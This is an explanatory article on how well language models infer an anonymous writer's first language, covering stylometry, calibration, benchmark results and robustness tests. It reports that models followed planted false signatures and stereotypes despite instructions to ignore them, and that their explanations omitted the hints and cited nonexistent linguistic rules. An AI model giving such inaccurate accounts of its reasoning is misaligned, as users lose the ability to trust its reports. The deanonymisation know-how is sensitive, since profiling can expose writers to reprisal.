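# How confident should language models be when they profile anonymous writers?

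## What does it mean to profile an anonymous writer?

Profiling an anonymous writer means inferring traits such as native language, region, age or gender from a text. It has long interested forensic linguists, security researchers and marketing departments, who used word counts and purpose-built software. Today anyone can try it by pasting an unsigned text into a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and asking about the author. The reply often combines an answer, reasons and a degree of confidence, and any one of these can be wrong even if the others are right.

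Take this invented comment from a forum for health workers:

> Problem in hospital pharmacy is never related with people, it is stock, and actual manager does not want to hear it. After last tram at 23:30 I walk home along the river.

A reader might ask a model for the first language, home region or name of the person who wrote an anonymous forum comment. The number of possible answers differs enormously among these questions. Perhaps seven thousand languages exist, though a few dozen would cover nearly everyone who posts in English on such a forum. There is no fixed list of regions, since the reader may mean a country, a dialect area or a city. The candidates for the name are all the people who could have posted the comment, and most of them have never published anything that a model could have learned from.

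Each inference also relies on different evidence. The missing "the" before "problem" is evidence of the writer's first language but hardly helps identify the city. The tram helps identify the city, but many people ride trams in countries they moved to as adults, so it is hardly evidence of first language. Naming the writer takes more than either clue. It requires a writing style the model has encountered before or a combination of facts that fits one person.

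Profiling can also cause harm. A wrong guess about first language is often just embarrassing, but it is more serious if a recruiter or a moderator acts on it. A wrong region can throw suspicion on the wrong community, and a wrong name attributes the comment to a stranger. A correct name may be worse for the writer, who has just complained about a manager and could lose their job. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest models' frequent success at naming authors as a threat to anonymity for this reason.

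Researchers distinguish profiling from authorship attribution, the task of naming the writer. Argamon, Koppel and colleagues explain in *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text* that attribution starts from writing samples by known candidates, while profiling has no such samples and relies on differences in how groups of people use a language. The organisers of PAN's *Author Profiling 2017*, a shared task in which research teams tested their software on the same Twitter feeds, made much the same distinction. They treated a writer's region as a question of "language variety", such as British or Australian English.

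### Style and content

Stylistic cues come from how someone writes, including their spelling, articles, word order and punctuation. Content cues come from what they write about, such as a place, a job or a topic. In the comment, "related with" is a stylistic cue and the hospital pharmacy is a content cue. Some details are both. The last tram's departure time is a content cue about the city, and writing it as "23:30" is a stylistic cue.

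Content often works better than style in tests, but researchers still distrust it. Argamon and colleagues trained software to use students' English essays to identify whether they came from Russia, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, France or Spain. It was right 82.3% of the time using content words and 65.1% using style features. But the words that best distinguished the Spanish students included "restoration", "comedy" and "hardcastle", which seem to come from a drama course and would not help the software recognise a Spaniard writing about something else. The students had written on assigned topics, and Argamon and colleagues concluded that the differences in content were most likely artifacts of the set-up.

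Rabinovich, Tsvetkov and Wintner (2018), in *Native Language Cognate Effects on Second Language Lexical Choice*, had the same worry about Reddit posts. They wanted only the traces of native language, so they set out to remove words that reflect a writer's country or the concerns of people there, such as "soviet" for Russians and Ukrainians, "wine" for the French and Italians, and "refugees" for Germans.

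Content can still be useful evidence, and the tram is probably the best evidence of the writer's region in the comment. The problem arises when a system relies on topic but its user believes it has recognised a style. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, measured the effect of topic by testing whether software could tell if two passages from podcast transcripts came from the same speaker. When both passages came from the same episode, so that topic no longer helped much to separate the speakers, the error rate of one standard text-comparison model rose from 0.350 to 0.460, where 0.5 is chance. Two large language models had lower error rates, but these also rose, from about 0.28 to between 0.32 and 0.35.

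### Traces of a first language

The request about first language belongs to a research field called native-language identification, which tries to predict a writer's first language from text in another language. It relies on transfer, also called crosslinguistic influence. *PASTRIE* (2021), a paper on prepositions in the English of Reddit users, defines transfer as the features of someone's second language that come from entrenched patterns in their first. The forum comment contains three textbook kinds of transfer.

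Articles are the best-known clue to a writer's native language. Japanese has no grammatical articles, and *Dango* (2026), a paper on modelling second-language learning, notes that Japanese learners often struggle with English ones. Argamon and colleagues found that Russian, Czech and Bulgarian students tended to leave out "the", and attributed this to Slavic languages having no definite article. That explanation works for Russian and Czech, but Bulgarian does have a definite article, attached to the end of the word, so the cause there must be something subtler.

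Writers also carry over prepositions from their first language. A Spanish speaker may write "related with" instead of "related to" because the Spanish phrase is *relacionado con*. In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Salle, 2023), GPT-4 cited this error as a sign of Spanish when asked to explain its guesses. The "actual" in "actual manager" is probably a false friend, a word that resembles one in the writer's own language but means something else. Spanish *actual*, French *actuel*, German *aktuell* and Polish *aktualny* all mean "current".

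The pharmacist's first language could be Polish or Czech, since either would explain all three cues. Spanish would explain the preposition and the false friend but not the missing articles, because Spanish uses articles freely. The cues in this comment were invented to agree unusually well, but they still leave a shortlist of languages, and their ranking depends partly on who posts on the forum.

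Many mistakes reveal little about a writer's first language, because learners of every background make them. In *Contrastive Analysis and Native Language Identification*, Wong and Dras used a grammar checker to count three types of error in essays by students with seven first languages. Misuse of articles and other determiners differed clearly between the groups. Mismatches of number, as in "many negative image", did not, and Wong and Dras suggest that these come from the difficulty of English itself and fade as learners improve. A classifier that saw only the three error counts picked the right language 24.6% of the time, where chance was 14.3%. The counts were therefore only weak evidence of first language, though the checker was crude, with a false positive rate of 48.2% on determiners, and a better one might have found more.

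Fluent writers make few such errors, so the remaining clues are in the words they prefer. Rabinovich and colleagues hypothesised that people choosing between English synonyms favour the one with a relative in their native language. "Heaven", for example, is Germanic, while "paradise" came from Greek through Latin and French. The pattern across more than a thousand such words was strong enough for them to rebuild a family tree of European languages from Reddit posts. However, they used millions of sentences and inferred each user's native language from their declared country. Two sentences about a pharmacy contain almost no evidence of this kind. Software may also be weakening these traces. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, found first languages harder to detect in recent research abstracts than in those from before modern machine translation.

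### With a list and without one

The difficulty of these tasks depends heavily on whether the model gets a list of possible answers. Tasks that provide a list are called closed-set, and the rest are called open-set.

Zhang and Salle ran both versions on essays from an English test. In the closed-set version, their instructions listed eleven languages and ruled out English, so random guessing would have been right one time in eleven. If the model named a language outside the list, they made it choose again. In the open-set version, they dropped the list. GPT-4's accuracy fell by five percentage points, and the answers for Turkish writers included Russian and Persian.

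Even the open version of the task was easier than profiling a writer on a forum. The instructions still told the model that the writers were not native speakers, and every essay came from one of the eleven groups. Someone asking about the pharmacy comment can't be sure that either is true of its writer. Polish and Czech were not among the eleven languages, so if the pharmacist is Polish, a model working from that list would be wrong whichever language it chose.

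The contrast is starker when the task is to name an author. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five plausible authors. It first let the models name anyone, but dropped that version because the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. Desai and colleagues offered no candidates and often got the right name, so open-set naming is now feasible. But success rates with five candidates and with none measure different abilities and should not be quoted interchangeably.

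### From the Federalist papers to language models

Stylometry, the statistical study of style, is much older than language models. Its most famous case is the *Federalist* papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 in support of the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison were each credited with twelve of the same papers. Average sentence length could not distinguish them, at 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison in the undisputed papers. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, instead compared how often each man used small words, avoiding words like "war", whose frequency depends on the topic. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. The counts favoured Madison for all twelve papers, often at odds of millions to one, though only 80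 to 1 for the weakest. Native-language identification came later, with Koppel, Schler and Zigdon (2005). Their paper, *Determining an author's native language by mining a text for errors*, used the frequencies of stylistic oddities to tell five first languages apart, with an accuracy of about 80% by Wong and Dras's account. Zhang and Salle applied large language models to the task in 2023.

### Confidence and calibration

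Mosteller and Wallace thought their own calculated odds were too high. The calculation assumed that one man or the other had written each paper independently and in his usual manner. It left out "outrageous events", such as heavy revision by the other man, as well as plain blunders. Allowing for these, they thought even odds of thousands to one might be a bit extreme. When a language model answers "Polish, 90% sure", it is similarly unclear how far to trust the 90%.

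The standard test is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and about 70 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 are correct, it is overconfident, and if 90 are, it is underconfident. Calibration applies to a set of answers, because a single reply about one comment is either right or wrong. The 70% attached to that reply is meaningful only if similar replies have a track record.

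Desai and colleagues report that when Claude Fable 5.2 gave an author's name with at least 25% confidence, the name was right 87% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show that the model was underconfident, because it covers every answer with a confidence from 25% to 100%. If most of those answers had a confidence near 90%, an accuracy of 87% is almost exactly what a calibrated model would achieve.

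A common way to put a number on all this is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of answers, pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and xᵢ is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose two models each guess the first language of 100 writers, and each gets 60 right. The first gives every answer a 90% probability. Its penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each correct answer and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each mistake, so its score, the average penalty, is (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81)/100 = 0.33. The second gives every answer a 60% probability, so its penalties are 0.16 and 0.36 and its score is 0.24. The two are equally accurate, but the first is overconfident and the second is calibrated. The first even does worse than a model that gives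 every answer a 50% probability, which would always score 0.25.

Modesty does not always win, though. If both models had got 90 right, the one at 90% would score 0.09 and the one at 60% would score 0.18, because now the cautious model is the miscalibrated one. For a model that always states the same probability p and is right a fraction a of the time, the score works out as

B = (p − a)² + a(1 − a)

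The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. The second depends on accuracy alone, and no change in the stated confidence can remove it.

High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration, or the reverse. A model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 60% confidence is badly calibrated. One that picks at random among eleven languages and reports 9% confidence each time is almost perfectly calibrated, even though it is nearly always wrong. The random guesser scores about 0.08, far better than the 0.24 of the calibrated model that got 60 out of 100 right, because it correctly assigns a low probability to each of its answers. When the score covers only a model's chosen answers, it is therefore a fair way to compare models of equal accuracy but a poor guide to which model is more useful.

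The original version of the score does not have this flaw. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, graded weather forecasts with a formula that adds up the squared gaps over every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2. Spreading belief evenly over eleven languages scores 0.91. The calibrated model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.62 if it divides the remaining 40% evenly among the other ten languages, so the better model now gets the better, lower score. Brier also wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he hopes to beat the score by stating only certainties when his skill does not justify it.

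## How accurately can models identify a writer's native language?

In 2023, GPT-4 correctly identified the writer's native language for 91.7% of the essays in the field's standard test, without any training for the task. Later studies found scores of around 90% on newer essays. But these tests use essays by language learners and a short list of possible languages, which makes them easier than identifying the native language of the person who wrote the forum comment about the pharmacy.

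The standard test, TOEFL11, uses essays from the TOEFL exam by native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Telugu and Turkish. The test set contains 1,100 of the 12,100 essays, 100 per language, and each essay is about 350 words long. Random guessing would be right 9.1% of the time. All eleven groups answered the same eight questions, so no group stands out just because it was assigned different topics.

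Software improved slowly on this test. In a 2013 contest on it with 29 teams, the winner got 83.6%, according to *Oracle and Human Baselines for Native Language Identification* (Malmasi, Tetreault and Dras, 2015). In 2018 Malmasi and Dras reached 86.8% by combining many classifiers based on features such as word sequences and grammatical patterns. In 2020 Lotfi and colleagues got 89.0% with GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-4. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on the essays from each language, then assigned each new essay to the language whose copy best predicted its words.

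All these systems had been trained on thousands of essays labelled with the writer's native language. Zhang and Salle gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no examples, only instructions to act as a forensic linguist and use clues such as spelling errors and word choice. GPT-3.5 was correct 74.0% of the time and GPT-4 91.7%. GPT-4's lead over GPT-2 is about 30 essays out of 1,100, so its lack of training for this task was more remarkable than its score.

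### What the set-up gives away

The closed-set rule against answering English mattered a lot for GPT-3.5, which first answered English for 12% of the essays. When Zhang and Salle asked it to choose again, it almost always chose French.

Without the list of languages to choose from, GPT-3.5 labelled 126 essays as English, and 97 of them were by speakers of Hindi or Telugu. This mistake is understandable, because many educated Indians use English daily, but it still counted as wrong. GPT-4 never answered English, even when it was free to. The test includes no native English speakers, so it's unclear how often GPT-4 would correctly recognise one.

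GPT-4's accuracy fell to 86.7% without the list of eleven languages. It got about 55 more essays wrong, but Zhang and Salle counted only 22 answers that named a language outside the eleven, so at least 33 of the additional errors were confusions among those eleven. The list may have helped by making the alternatives explicit. The wording of the request could also explain the drop, since the closed-set version repeated the question after each essay and the open-set version did not.

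The test set also contains equal numbers of writers from each language. Forums rarely do, and this difference affects how much confidence an answer deserves.

### Near misses

GPT-4's most common confusion was between Hindi and Telugu. Zhang and Salle mention the usual hypothesis that speakers of both languages learned the variety of English taught in India. Shared grammar is a less obvious explanation because the languages belong to different families. If the usual hypothesis is right, GPT-4 probably got some answers right by recognising Indian English, and its choice between Hindi and Telugu was closer to a guess.

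Chinese, Japanese and Korean were also confused with one another. In *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification*, Ng and Markov (2024) found similar mistakes on ICLE-NLI, a second test with 770 essays by advanced learners from seven language backgrounds. On that test, GPT-4 mistook Bulgarian writers for Russians.

A broader answer is therefore safer than a specific one. If a model identifies the pharmacist's first language as Polish, "probably a Slavic language" is better supported. Asking for a second choice also helps. When Malmasi and colleagues pooled the votes of the 2013 contest's systems, the most common answer was right 84.5% of the time, and the right answer was among the top two 92.2% of the time. Hindi and Telugu accounted for about a quarter of the cases in which the right answer came second.

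### Human experts

People seem to be much worse at this task, though the evidence is thin. Malmasi and colleagues recruited ten professors and researchers who spoke several languages and had some exposure to the relevant learners' English. Each read 30 TOEFL11 essays and chose each writer's native language from only five options: Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi and Spanish. They averaged 37.3% accuracy, compared with 20% for chance. The best participant got 16 essays right, or 53.3%, while conventional software retrained on the same five languages got 73.3%.

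The size of that gap is hard to interpret. Malmasi and colleagues deliberately picked 15 essays that most contest systems got right and 15 that were difficult for those systems, so the software's perfect score on the easy half partly reflects that selection. On the hard half, the software got seven right and the best human got six, but there the selection put the software at a disadvantage. Some participants also said they had seen little writing by Arabic, German or Hindi speakers.

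This pilot study predates large language models. But even people with relevant experience were usually wrong, which suggests that a reader who finds a model's guess plausible has not usefully checked it.

### Open-weight models and fine-tuning

GPT-4's result did not carry over to smaller models. Ng and Markov repeated the experiment with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They also fine-tuned each model, training it further on essays labelled with the writer's native language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models chose from a list of languages.

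| Model | TOEFL11, untuned | TOEFL11, fine-tuned | ICLE-NLI, untuned | ICLE-NLI, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.7 | – | 95.5 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.0 | – | 81.2 | – |
| LLaMA-3 (8B) | 56.8 | 85.3 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| Mistral (7B) | 35.6 | 89.8 | 53.1 | 83.2 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | 29.2 | 78.7 | 29.2 | 42.9 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 18.2 | 65.6 | 33.6 | 51.4 |
| Gemma (7B) | 13.6 | 90.3 | 28.2 | 96.6 |

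The untuned models' accuracy ranged from 13.6% to 75.8%, and all of them did worse than a simple classifier that only counted words. But fine-tuning moved Gemma from last place to first, and it beat GPT-4 on ICLE-NLI. Gemma probably had the ability to pick up the relevant patterns, since its accuracy rose from near chance to above 90%. Before fine-tuning, Gemma had answered French for most essays and LLaMA-2 had answered Chinese, which suggests that each was defaulting to one language.

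But fine-tuning requires labelled essays from every language on the list, and the test essays came from the same collection as the training essays. Someone who pastes a comment into a chatbot is using a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for this task, so the figures for untuned models are closer to their situation.

### Had the models already seen the essays?

Ng and Markov were suspicious of the gap between GPT-4 and the untuned open-weight models. OpenAI does not disclose its training data, and if that data included the test essays and their labels, GPT-4's high score could reflect memorization.

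Zhang and Salle thought this unlikely because, as far as they knew, the TOEFL11 texts were not publicly available, although researchers can obtain them. This is a fairly good reason, since a model would need to have seen the labels as well as the essays, but it isn't proof. Ng and Markov also suspected that LLaMA-3, an open-weight model, may have seen ICLE-NLI, because it did unusually well on that collection and gained only 2.7 points from fine-tuning.

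Model size could explain much of the gap. The models that Ng and Markov tested had at most 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. *Cross-Genre Native Language Identification with Open-Source Large Language Models* (Nicholls and Alperin, 2025) tested larger ones on TOEFL11. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 got 59.2% with 8 billion parameters and 84.0% with 70 billion. The larger version came much closer to GPT-4, and a leak isn't needed to explain the improvement.

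*Multilingual Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Goswami, Zampieri and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a leak. It compared GPT-4's scores across five collections. Untuned GPT-4 got 83% on TOEFL11 but only 39% on FCE, a set of English exam scripts by speakers of 16 languages. It also scored well below 83% on texts by learners of other languages: 31% for Italian, 52% for Norwegian and 45% for Portuguese. Goswami and colleagues thought the TOEFL11 score was unusually high and might indicate contamination.

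However, the other collections may be harder. Goswami and colleagues also trained a conventional classifier on each collection, which could not have memorised the test essays. Its accuracy fell 37 points, from 84% on TOEFL11 to 47% on FCE, while GPT-4's fell 44 points. FCE has more languages to choose from, several of them closely related, and far fewer training essays.

The results for Italian, Norwegian and Portuguese are worse for GPT-4, because the conventional classifier beat it on all three, scoring 66%, 76% and 59%. GPT-4 may just have been weaker outside English. Fine-tuning raised its scores to 79%, 92% and 86% on these languages, 83% on FCE and 92% on TOEFL11. The gain was nine points on TOEFL11 and at least 40 on every other test. A leak would produce this pattern, but so would TOEFL11 being the easiest test.

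GPT-4's scores on TOEFL11 also differ by almost nine points between Zhang and Salle's study and this one, although the instructions were nearly the same. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4, and Zhang and Salle made the model try again when its answer was not on the list. Either way, 91.7% is a less precise estimate of GPT-4's accuracy than it looks.

In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) propose a third explanation, that models rely on what writers say about their lives. A German student might mention the *Abitur*, the school-leaving exam. They tested Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, on writers whose first language was French, German, Italian or Spanish. It scored 96.5 out of 100 on TOEFL11 essays and 89.9 on essays from Write & Improve, a website where learners practise English. These are macro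 F1 scores, which are close to accuracy when the groups are equally large. The Write & Improve collection came out after the model's training, so a leak is unlikely to explain the second score.

Content cues are harder to rule out. Hiding the names of people, places and organisations barely changed the scores, so the model did not depend on those names. But customs and opinions remained in the text, and false cultural hints could easily mislead the models. Uluslu and colleagues also had some copies of the model list the language errors in an essay and another copy identify the writer's native language from those lists. This procedure scored only 73.7 on the TOEFL11 essays, which probably understates the value of style because a list of errors omits correct but unusual phrasing.

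Models may have scored higher on TOEFL11 because its essays leaked into their training data, but nobody outside the companies that built them can confirm or rule this out. A leak cannot fully explain the scores, because models do almost as well on newer essays. It is less clear how much of that success comes from style.

### Tests in 2026

Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) used a somewhat stricter test in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*. They took 450 Write & Improve essays from nine language backgrounds, hid names and non-English words, and let the models answer "Other". GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, was right 88.9% of the time. Qwen3.6-Plus, a Chinese model from 2026, was right only 75.6% of the time, so newer models are not necessarily better at this task. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 28.7% when another AI model paraphrased the essays first.

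The highest scores so far come from a method that never asks the model for an answer. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, put a sentence before each essay stating that an English learner with a certain first language wrote it. They then measured how probable the model found the essay's words, and repeated this for every language on the list. The score for a language ℓ is

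S(ℓ) = Σ log p(xₜ | ℓ, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the essay's t-th token (a word or piece of a word), and p is the probability the model gives it after reading the opening sentence and all earlier tokens. The predicted native language is the one with the highest score. Suppose an essay scores −1,200 with "Turkish" in the opening sentence and −1,203 with "Japanese". With natural logarithms, this means the essay is e³, or about 20, times as probable under the model with "Turkish" as with "Japanese".

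With this method, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 96.0% on nine of the TOEFL11 languages, 92.0% on the Write & Improve essays and 84.1% on transcripts of spoken English from six language groups. The best earlier results were 95.1%, 88.9% and 83.3%, so it classified about eight more essays correctly on the first test and two more transcripts on the last. GPT-4 had scored the 95.1%, compared with 91.7% on all eleven TOEFL11 languages. The nine-language test leaves out Telugu and Korean, which removes some of the hardest distinctions.

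The smaller Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, was right about half as often when Uluslu and colleagues simply asked it for the writer's language as when they compared probabilities. This supports the idea that small models contain more information about first languages than their answers show, and that Ng and Markov's low figures partly measured how badly those models answered the question. But chatbot users get the answer and usually can't compare the probabilities.

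No one seems to have published a test of the strongest models of late 2026 on native-language identification. They are much more capable than GPT-4 in general, so they would probably match its score on TOEFL11, but this is a guess. Even a perfect score would add little evidence, because scores are already close to the maximum and there would be more reason than before to suspect that the models had seen the essays in training.

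### How much text a model needs

Models tend to be more accurate on longer texts. When Zhang and Salle truncated the TOEFL11 essays, GPT-4's accuracy rose with length until about 1,250 characters, or roughly 240 words at the essays' average word length, and then levelled off. Uluslu and colleagues tested their probability method on openings of 50 to 250 words and found that large gains often came between 50 and 150 words.

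Informal writing may require more text than essays do. On Reddit comments, Nicholls and Alperin found that accuracy improved with length up to about 1,200 tokens, or perhaps 900 words. They had joined separate comments by the same person and hidden many of the nouns, so the texts were choppy and lacked some of their original clues. Their figure and the one for essays are averages for particular collections, not minimums that apply everywhere.

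The pharmacy comment has 32 words and about 170 characters, well below any of these levels. Zhang and Salle noticed that the GPT models often declined to answer when a text had fewer than 100 characters, citing insufficient evidence. The comment is just long enough that a model might well answer, but we can infer very little from 90% accuracy on whole essays about how often such an answer would be right.

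## Why does native-language accuracy fall outside the standard tests?

Learners wrote the essays in the standard tests with little or no help, and the details they mention about home tend to point to the same native language as their grammar. When researchers changed these conditions in separate experiments, accuracy usually fell, in the worst cases to below random guessing.

### False hints

The 2025 study in which Uluslu and colleagues had models list language errors was mainly about misleading clues. They took 440 TOEFL11 essays by native speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish and added a short ending to each. The ending was either a signature, such as "Giulia Rossi" with the address of an English school in Milan, or a national stereotype. The Italian stereotype was about drinking espresso at the bar, and the German one was about bottle-return machines and roads with no speed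 limit. In some runs the ending matched the writer's real first language, and in others it pointed to one of the other three. They always told the model to ignore names, addresses, institutions, locations and cultural references.

Uluslu and colleagues reported macro F1 scores, which combine two kinds of success. For Italian, precision is the share of the model's "Italian" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of Italian writers that it identifies. F1 is their harmonic mean:

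F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each language, here multiplied by 100. A model that keeps giving the same answer scores poorly on it. If a model labeled all 440 writers as native Spanish speakers, its accuracy would be 25%, but its macro F1 would be only 10, because its F1 would be 40 for Spanish and 0 for each of the other three languages.

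The table gives the scores of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The last column gives the scores for a procedure that splits the work between several copies of the model.

| Ending added to the essay | Ordinary request | Names redacted | Separate experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 96.4 | 73.7 |
| True signature | 100.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |
| True stereotype | 99.8 | 99.9 | 74.0 |
| False signature | 24.6 | 95.6 | 73.2 |
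| False stereotype | 31.0 | 28.3 | 73.1 |

The instruction to ignore the hints did not work. Llama scored about 25, the same as random guessing would, but it wasn't guessing. Following every false hint would have produced a score of 0, so Llama probably followed most of them. Its explanations did not mention the hints and often cited linguistic rules that do not exist.

Kimi K2, a much larger Chinese model, did no better. Its score fell from 93.9 to 23.0 with a false signature and to 20.1 with a false stereotype. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fell from 72.7 to 13.6 with a false signature but only to 50.5 with a false stereotype, perhaps because it had learned less about national stereotypes. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may follow the instruction better.

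Redacting the names of people, places and organisations almost completely repaired the damage from false signatures, but it did nothing about the stereotypes, which contain no names. Anyone who wants to clean a text before asking about it will find a remark about siestas harder to remove than a list of names. Such a remark may also be innocent, since a Polish pharmacist who works in Seville could mention siestas without meaning to mislead anyone.

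### Separate experts

Uluslu and colleagues designed the last procedure in the table to keep cultural hints from influencing the decision. One copy of the model lists grammatical errors, such as wrong word order. Another lists errors in single words, including misspellings and false friends. A third looks for odd phrases that may be literal translations, such as "strong rain". For each error, the copy records the words, the error type and a brief explanation. The instructions for these three copies omit the goal of identifying a first language and forbid remarks about culture. A final copy receives the three lists and picks one of the four languages.

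Uluslu and colleagues write that this final copy isn't given the essay, although their published prompt for it has a slot for a text. The results suggest that the slot was empty, since a false stereotype barely changed the scores. The list of odd phrases was the most useful, scoring 70.9 by itself against 62.8 for grammar and 55.5 for single words.

The procedure was less stable on essays from the Write & Improve website, where Llama's scores ranged from 58.3 with a false stereotype to 71.6 with a true one. The lists of errors probably still contained some cultural content.

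### How much of the score came from content?

On unaltered TOEFL11 essays, the separate experts scored 22.8 points lower than the ordinary request. Uluslu and colleagues think this suggests that the ordinary score partly reflects cultural cues. They may be right, but the gap does not measure how much those cues helped.

The lists also leave out much of the writer's style, so the gap is better read as a rough upper limit on what content added. If the lists contain no content, style alone is enough to score about 74, and content added at most 23 points.

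The false hints do not settle the question either. They show which kind of evidence a model follows when the two conflict, but an ordinary exam essay probably contains few remarks as blunt as the planted ones. A model could follow such remarks when they appear and rely on style otherwise.

Some evidence also suggests that high accuracy didn't depend on obvious content. Uluslu and colleagues hid names, nationalities and non-English words before their token-probability test, and accuracy still reached 96.0%. But customs and opinions remained in those essays too, so a better test would keep the content and change the style.

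### Edited essays

Uluslu and colleagues did roughly this in their 2026 study of editing, comparing GPT-4o's accuracy on 450 Write & Improve essays with its accuracy on four edited versions of each. The table shows how the edits affected one phrase by a native Hindi speaker.

| Version | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "searches the way how to learn english" | 88.9% |
| Human correction of errors only | "searches for the way to learn English" | 85.1% |
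| Automatic correction of errors only | "searches for the way to learn English" | 84.2% |
| Grammar correction by GPT-4o-mini | "searches for ways to learn English" | 64.9% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | "seeks ways to improve their skills" | 28.7% |

Human correction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 3.8 points, so the model could identify most writers' native languages from phrasing that was correct but slightly foreign. This may also explain much of the 22.8-point gap, because the separate experts mostly relied on mistakes.

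The paraphrase test tells us more about the role of content. GPT-4o-mini was told to keep the meaning and tone, so most opinions and anecdotes should have survived. If GPT-4o had mainly relied on them, its accuracy would have stayed high. Instead, it fell to 28.7%, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine languages. A paraphrase can blur content too, and content may help more in combination with style. Still, the result suggests that most of the accuracy on these essays came from how people wrote. Models seem to use style when they have no other clues, but ignore it when a cultural cue suggests a different answer.

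The fourth row of the table is probably the most worrying for someone with a pasted text. Many people ask a chatbot to fix their grammar and would not think of the result as rewritten. Yet GPT-4o-mini's corrections differed from the human ones in about a quarter of the words, and accuracy fell by 24 points. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) similarly reports that when a model edited essays that people had written, the results were far from both the drafts and the edits that people would have made themselves.

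GPT-4o could have answered "Other" once the evidence was gone, but after the grammar correction it mostly swapped one of the nine languages for another. "Other" became much more common only after the paraphrase, and even then GPT-4o often answered Spanish. Qwen3.6-Plus, whose accuracy fell from 75.6% to 25.3%, most often defaulted to Chinese. Uluslu and colleagues suspect that the models associate generic learner English with the largest groups of learners in their training data. If so, an answer of "Spanish" for a smooth, bland text may reflect the model's training data more than the writer's native language.

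### Academic abstracts since 2015

Editing software was common long before chatbots, and Utami and Sasano tried to measure its effect on real publications. They collected 1,200 abstracts of computational linguistics papers from three periods: up to 2015, 2016 to 2022, and 2023 to 2025. The boundaries mark the arrival of Google's neural translation system and of GPT-4. Each period had 50 abstracts from each of eight language varieties: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A random guess among the eight would be right 12.5% of the time.

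They fine-tuned two open-weight models on other abstracts labelled the same way. They also tried the untuned models with a few examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 0.728 | 0.650 | 0.633 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.718 | 0.628 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3-14B, few-shot | 0.378 | 0.181 | 0.145 |
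| Gemma 3 12B, few-shot | 0.304 | 0.258 | 0.191 |

Without fine-tuning, both models did much worse, and by the last period Qwen was hardly better than chance. Both models often answered "American English" even though the prompt included a warning that fluency is not evidence of a native speaker.

For the fine-tuned models, most of the decline in accuracy came before chatbots. Qwen classified only seven fewer abstracts out of 400 correctly in the last period than in the middle one, and neither model's change between those periods was statistically significant. The earlier drop was significant for both. Translation software may have started the trend, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

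British English became especially hard to recognise. Gemma identified 26 of the 50 British abstracts from the first period but only 8 from the last, and it misclassified most of the others as American. Chinese remained as easy to detect as before. Utami and Sasano speculate that Chinese researchers use domestic AI tools, which may smooth English differently.

The errors also show that a model's answers can be much more trustworthy for one language than for another, which a single accuracy figure doesn't reveal. In the last period, Qwen labelled only 15 abstracts as Japanese, all correctly. It labelled about 106 as Korean, but only 49 of those labels were correct.

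Utami and Sasano then had AI models rewrite the abstracts, using three prompts that ranged from proofreading to a full rewrite. No model classified text it had rewritten. For the oldest abstracts, the Qwen classifier's macro F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.726 to 0.462 after GPT-4o's rewriting and to 0.372 after Gemma's. The Gemma classifier's score fell from 0.715 to 0.528 after GPT-4o's rewriting and to 0.569 after Qwen's. Even for the newest abstracts, scores fell by between 0.198 and 0.263. Real authors probably use AI more selectively, and Utami and Sasano treat the results as an upper bound on the present effect of AI rewriting.

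The weakest part of the study is its labels, which were inferred without asking the authors for their first language. A small Qwen model guessed two likely countries of origin from each author's name, and the label counted only if the author's institution was in one of them. The first, second and last authors all had to match, and the study then took the country's main official language as their first language. Utami and Sasano checked the evaluation labels by hand and thought almost all were right. But the method would mislabel someone who had a Chinese name and worked in China but grew up in the United States, and it leaves out native English speakers whose names do not look English.

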